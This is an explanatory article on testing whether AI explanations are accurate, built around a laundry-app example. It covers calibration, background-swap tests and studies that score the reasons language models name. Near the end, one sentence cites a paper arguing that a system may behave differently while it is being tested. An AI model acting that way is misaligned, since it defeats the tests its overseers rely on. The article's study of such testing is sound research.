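The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice. Participants who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. The missing step belonged in the plan, so this omission differs from leaving out a model's reasoning. Still, designers have reason to doubt that users will notice what a fluent text leaves out.

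### Choosing the words

None of these experiments compared wordings for a laundry app, so their implications for the wording are partly guesswork. Suppose the developers are choosing between these two texts:

- "Wash it cold because it's wool."
- "The app classified the photo as wool (82%). For wool, we advise a cold wash."

"Because it's wool" states a prediction as a fact, and it is ambiguous when dark dye also calls for cold water. The longer text separates the prediction from the rule, so an owner who knows the jumper is acrylic can see that the prediction is wrong, and one who disagrees with the rule about wool can dispute it. The text doesn't state that the rule produced the advice, but most readers will assume it did, so the developers should make sure that this is true.

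The 82% figure needs as much care as the words around it. The fact-checking experiment suggests that people may rely more on predictions with higher stated certainty even when that certainty doesn't indicate whether the model is right. This is another reason not to print a confidence figure before checking its calibration. Naming a second fibre, as in "wool or acrylic", may also make people less likely to over-rely on the app. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people over-relied on panels of AI advisers that agreed, and that one dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Here, though, both fibres come from the same adviser, so naming a second one might not have the same effect.

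Neither text stops a reader from imagining that the app recognised the ribbed knit. The developers could add a disclaimer such as "This does not show how the model reasoned". Of the experiments described here, the scope disclosure condition in *Explanation Navigator* comes closest to testing one, and it did help. But that chatbot responded to a question the person had just asked and explained why a particular conclusion was unsupported. A fixed line at the bottom of the screen does neither. The people in the baseline condition had a fixed note about what their explanation communicated, and they still missed more than 70% of the unsupported conclusions. (Since no group went without the note, it could have helped a little.)

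Xuan and colleagues also advise against listing every limitation in advance, because readers would have to work out which ones matter to them. That favours explaining a limitation when a user's question raises it. If an owner taps "How did it know?", the app could reply, "The app can't tell you which part of the photo it relied on. You can check the care label to find out whether the jumper is wool." This reply states the limitation and offers another way to get the information the owner probably wants, much as the full Explanation Navigator did.

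In the online experiment, people who received scope disclosure alone understood the importance chart better than the baseline group did but rated it as less detailed, which might tempt a company to leave out the first sentence. The rating recovered when the chatbot also offered a complementary explanation, which is another reason to mention the care label.

The suggestion to check the care label should also appear beside the advice, without requiring a tap. In the fact-checking experiment, almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues suggest that more people opened the documents in their experiment because they were in the same window. Checking a care label takes more effort than opening a document on the screen, so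 fewer people may do it, but those who do will learn more about the fibre than they could from any account of the model's reasoning.

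## How can such an explanation be tested without looking inside the model?

An owner can check one prediction by reading the care label. Developers and outside auditors can check the whole explanation by running the app on many inputs, changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. Engineers call this black-box testing because it uses only a system's inputs and outputs. It suits the jumper text, which doesn't describe the computation in between.

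### Four checks on the jumper text

| What a reader expects | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The predicted attributes are usually right | Compare predictions with care labels |
| "82%" is accurate for jumpers like this one | Compare confidence with accuracy in separate groups of photos |
| The advice follows the printed rule | Change the attributes in the app's record |
| Nothing missing from the text changes the advice | Change the photo but not the garment |

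The developers' earlier calibration table covered 200 garments that the app had labelled "wool", of which 151 were wool. The table doesn't show how many wool jumpers the app misses, so the developers also need to test the app on garments chosen by their care labels. If the app recognises only 70 of 100 wool jumpers, some of the other 30 may end up in a warm machine wash.

An overall confidence figure can hide large differences between groups. In the same table, 42 of the 60 garments with a mean confidence of 0.82 were wool. Suppose 40 of the 60 photos showed the brand label and 36 of those garments were wool, but only 6 of the other 20 were. The figure should then be about 90% with a label and 30% without. Temperature scaling would lower it to 70% for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. (Six out of 20 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%, but even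 the upper end is well below 82%.)

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found a gap of this kind in models that match images to text. They used photos of water and land birds on water or land backgrounds. Each model could abstain when its confidence fell below a single threshold. When OpenAI's CLIP answered for about 80% of the photos, 9.8% of its answers were wrong overall, but 28.1% were wrong for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

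To check the printed rule, the tester leaves the photo alone and edits the record. Replacing "wool" with "cotton" should change the advice from hand washing to machine washing, but the water should stay cold because of the dark dye:

| Attributes in the record | Advice under the rule |
|---|---|
| Wool, dark | Hand wash, cold |
| Cotton, dark | Machine wash, cold |
| Wool, pale | Hand wash, cold |
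| Cotton, pale | Machine wash, 40 °C |

An app that still recommends a hand wash for cotton isn't following its rule. The tester needs all four rows, because an app that always recommended cold water would pass the first three. The tester can also try wool scores of 0.69 and 0.71, which fall on either side of the threshold. Scores of 0.03 and 0.30 should give the same recommendation unless the app exploits leakage. Changing any attributes in the record that the text doesn't mention should have no effect.

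For the last check, the tester cuts the jumper out of its shop photo and pastes it onto a photo of a bedroom floor. The fibre and the dye are the same, so the advice should be too. If it isn't, the predicted attributes help to locate the problem:

| Predicted attributes | Advice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No effect found for this photo |
| Same | Different | Something missing from the text affects the advice |
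| Different | Different, as the rule requires | The rule works, but the background affects the prediction |
| Different | Same | The change was too small to matter, or the advice ignores the attributes |

Suppose the wool score falls from 0.82 to 0.40 when the user photographs the garment on the bedroom floor, and the app switches to recommending a machine wash. The printed rule is still accurate, and the error is in the step that predicts "wool" from the photo.

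### Separating the background from the editing

The advice might also change because the pasted jumper has rough edges. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) controlled for this by pasting objects onto backgrounds from photos of either the same class of object or a random class. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 96.2% of the original photos correctly, compared with 82.3% of those with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random ones. Most of the fall therefore occurred even with same-class backgrounds, and only 6 points came from changing the background's class. Across the ten networks they compared, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points.

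Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, turn the same idea into a measure of how much a model relies on a misleading cue:

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit.

For the laundry app, the tester replaces the shop background in each photo with a bedroom floor, and uses a different shop background as the control. Suppose the tester tries 200 photos. The advice changes for 2 of them when the tester submits the same photo again, for 14 with another shop background, and for 38 with the bedroom floor. The effect of moving from shop to bedroom is (38 − 14) / 200, or 12 percentage points, rather than 38 / 200, or 19 points.

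The tester can also cover the jumper completely and leave the background. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models can use the background to recognise a masked object. If the laundry app still outputs "wool" when only the shop table is visible, it is guessing from the surroundings.

### The BNY study of named reasons

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested explanations in a similar way at BNY, a US bank. They had language models read 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 features such as age and financial goals, and recommend one of 13 financial advisors for each client. In a second task, the models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, from categories such as profanity or requests for illegal advice. After each decision, the model listed, in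 order, the three factors it said had influenced it most.

The models had to choose factors from a fixed list. When they could use their own words, about 93% of the positions in their advisor explanations changed text on repeated queries, compared with 24% with fixed names. Attribute-based explanations share this advantage because their attributes already have fixed names.

Pawar and colleagues then gave each factor *f* two scores. Necessity measures how often the decision changes when only that factor changes:

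PN(*f*) = trials with a different decision / valid trials.

Sufficiency measures how often the decision stays the same when that factor remains and the others disappear:

PS(*f*) = trials with the original decision / valid trials.

Each score came from up to three trials. For advisor necessity, the researchers replaced a value with a very different one, such as an age at the other end of the scale. For sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 features with "unknown". In the risk task, they deleted passages. (Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for highlighted text rest on a similar idea.)

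If the laundry app follows its handwritten rule, its attributes would get these scores:

| Attribute | Hand wash: necessity | Hand wash: sufficiency | Cold water: necessity | Cold water: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark dye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Either attribute alone is enough for cold water, so a tester who checked only whether each attribute was necessary would wrongly conclude that the text's reasons for cold water were made up.

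The language models' stated reasons only partly matched the scores. The correlations below compare the order in which a model named its three factors with the order of their scores, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only three factors, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

| Average result | Advisors | Risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
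| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The named factors were far from random. If all 18 client features had different scores, a random choice of three would match the top three once in 816 attempts on average. Omission rates were lower for risk ratings partly because the models had fewer factors to choose from, with at most four risky passages in a prompt. Even so, the models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to get round a model's safety rules) most often in that task, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced their ratings more.

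The omission rates probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. For advisors, the rates come from comparing the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed factors with the lowest-scoring of three named ones. With so few trials per score, random error makes the unnamed factor more likely to score higher. The prompt also called for a single ranking based on both whether changing a factor would alter the outcome (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency). For advisors, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named factors had an average correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so often no single order could match both.

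The averages cover what Pawar and colleagues call eight models, but four of these are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 therefore accounts for half of each average, though this does allow a comparison of reasoning levels:

| GPT-5.4 reasoning | Advisors: omitted a more sufficient factor | Risk ratings: omitted a more sufficient factor | Advisors: correlation with necessity |
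|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 |

Choosing which factors to name and ranking them are separate skills. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 was less likely to leave out a more sufficient factor, but it didn't consistently rank the factors it named any better. For advisors, Opus 4.6 left out stronger factors less often than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5's rankings matched the scores better.

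The scores also depend on the replacement text. In a separate check on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing the top-ranked risky passage with a different kind of risk gave a necessity score of 0.706. Replacing it with another passage of the same kind gave 0.311, and the scores for the second and third factors were almost the same. The same-kind replacement is the closest thing in the study to a control edit, and its result suggests that some of the measured necessity comes from changing the text at all. Even a one-point change in the rating counted as a different decision, and Pawar and colleagues don't report how often the decision changed when they submitted the same input again.

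For the laundry app, replacing "wool" with "cashmere" would be a useful control. Cashmere also needs gentle washing, so the advice should stay the same if the app has a rule for cashmere.

Pawar and colleagues limit their conclusions to observable behaviour on synthetic inputs. They don't claim to recover the models' internal reasoning, and they didn't examine whether the recommendations were good or whether the explanations helped anyone. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so other settings may give different results. The bank hasn't released the synthetic records, so nobody outside it can repeat the test exactly.

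### Reasons that matter to other models

Pawar and colleagues tested each explanation on the model that gave it. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart (2026) instead tested whether the reasons a language model gives are relevant to other models. They gave two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 facts about a customer and a grocery item, such as how often the customer bought it and when they last did. Each model estimated how likely the customer was to buy the item in their next order and named the three facts that were the strongest evidence.

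The researchers then replaced those three facts with their medians from the training data and gave the altered data to two other recommenders, XGBoost and a neural network. If the facts contained useful information, these recommenders should have become worse at predicting the next order. The table shows how much XGBoost's ranking quality, measured from 0 to 1, fell for its top five items. A larger drop means the chosen facts were more useful.

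| Method that chose the three facts | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| SHAP, applied to XGBoost | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients, applied to the neural network | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.147 |

GPT-4o did well on the Instacart data, but on the Dunnhumby data, hiding the facts it chose slightly improved XGBoost's ranking. Adding percentiles to the facts and rewording the prompt helped GPT-4o on all 18 measures for the company data, but on only 7 for Instacart and 8 for Dunnhumby. With just 100 customers per dataset, the small differences may be due to chance.

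The language model was much better at describing its chosen facts than at choosing them. In 3,599 Instacart explanations, 99.6% of the numbers matched the evidence. An app that checked only whether its text copied the record correctly would not detect poorly chosen facts.

Cao and colleagues' test can support a justification, but it can't show whether the language model used the named facts, because they never changed those facts and reran the model. A similar test for the laundry app would hide "wool" from two other washing advisers and see whether their advice got worse. That could show that fibre is relevant to washing, but a lender that must give its actual reasons would have to test its own model.

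### What passing the tests leaves open

If a tester swaps the backgrounds of 200 photos and the advice never changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), assuming the photos are a random sample of those that users take. If the photos all come from shops, the result provides little evidence about photos taken in bedrooms.

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) describes this limit in general terms. A test can show that a system does something, but not that it never does something else. "The background never changes the advice" is a prohibition, which one counterexample can refute but no number of successful tests can prove. "The app can recommend a machine wash" is an obligation, which one example proves. The paper also notes that everyday testing often assumes a system is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the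 same output for the same input. If a language model writes the advice, the output may vary for the same photo, so a photo that passed a test once may fail it later.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if it does, good behaviour under a finite test doesn't show how the system will behave elsewhere.

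When features are correlated, covering only one can hide an influence, as with the brand label and the paper tag, so the tester also has to cover them together. In the advisor task, a model could infer a client's wealth from income, investible assets or net worth, so changing only one might make wealth seem less important than it is. Testing every pair of the 18 features would take 153 combinations per client, and testing every possible set would take more than 260,000.

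Some substitutions produce inputs that nobody would encounter. Moving a client's age to the other end of the scale could create a 25-year-old with the priorities of someone about to retire. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a median can be unnatural for a yes-or-no feature. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that an explanation may not be useful to a clinician if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible edit.

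Tests on edited photos can still help predict how models behave on unedited ones. Mohammad and Younis measured how strongly models relied on misleading words pasted into images, and used this to predict which models would fail on photographs of objects with real handwritten stickers. For nine models that they hadn't used to design the measure, the rank correlation was 0.93.

A realistic edit may also change more than the tester intended. A bedroom floor is probably darker than a shop table, so the lighting could have caused the new advice. The tester could change the brightness and the background separately. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that a drop in accuracy on new backgrounds doesn't necessarily mean a model relied on the old ones, and that high accuracy doesn't prove it relied on the object.

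Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show in *Would this change your answer?* how a series of edits can narrow down a cause. Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range also triggered it, and other neutral names suppressed it. This is good evidence that the names caused the error, but it doesn't show how the network processed them. The researchers caution that many of the explanations their method produces are probably partly wrong, however convincing they sound.

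Researchers disagree about whether tests like these measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model could use one process to answer and another to explain, and its answer and explanation could still agree. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input. Both points are sound. If removing the label changes "wool" to "acrylic", the prediction does depend on the label, but the model could be reading the brand name or reacting to a red rectangle.

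Looking inside the model may not settle which of these the model is doing. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI systems three tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone.
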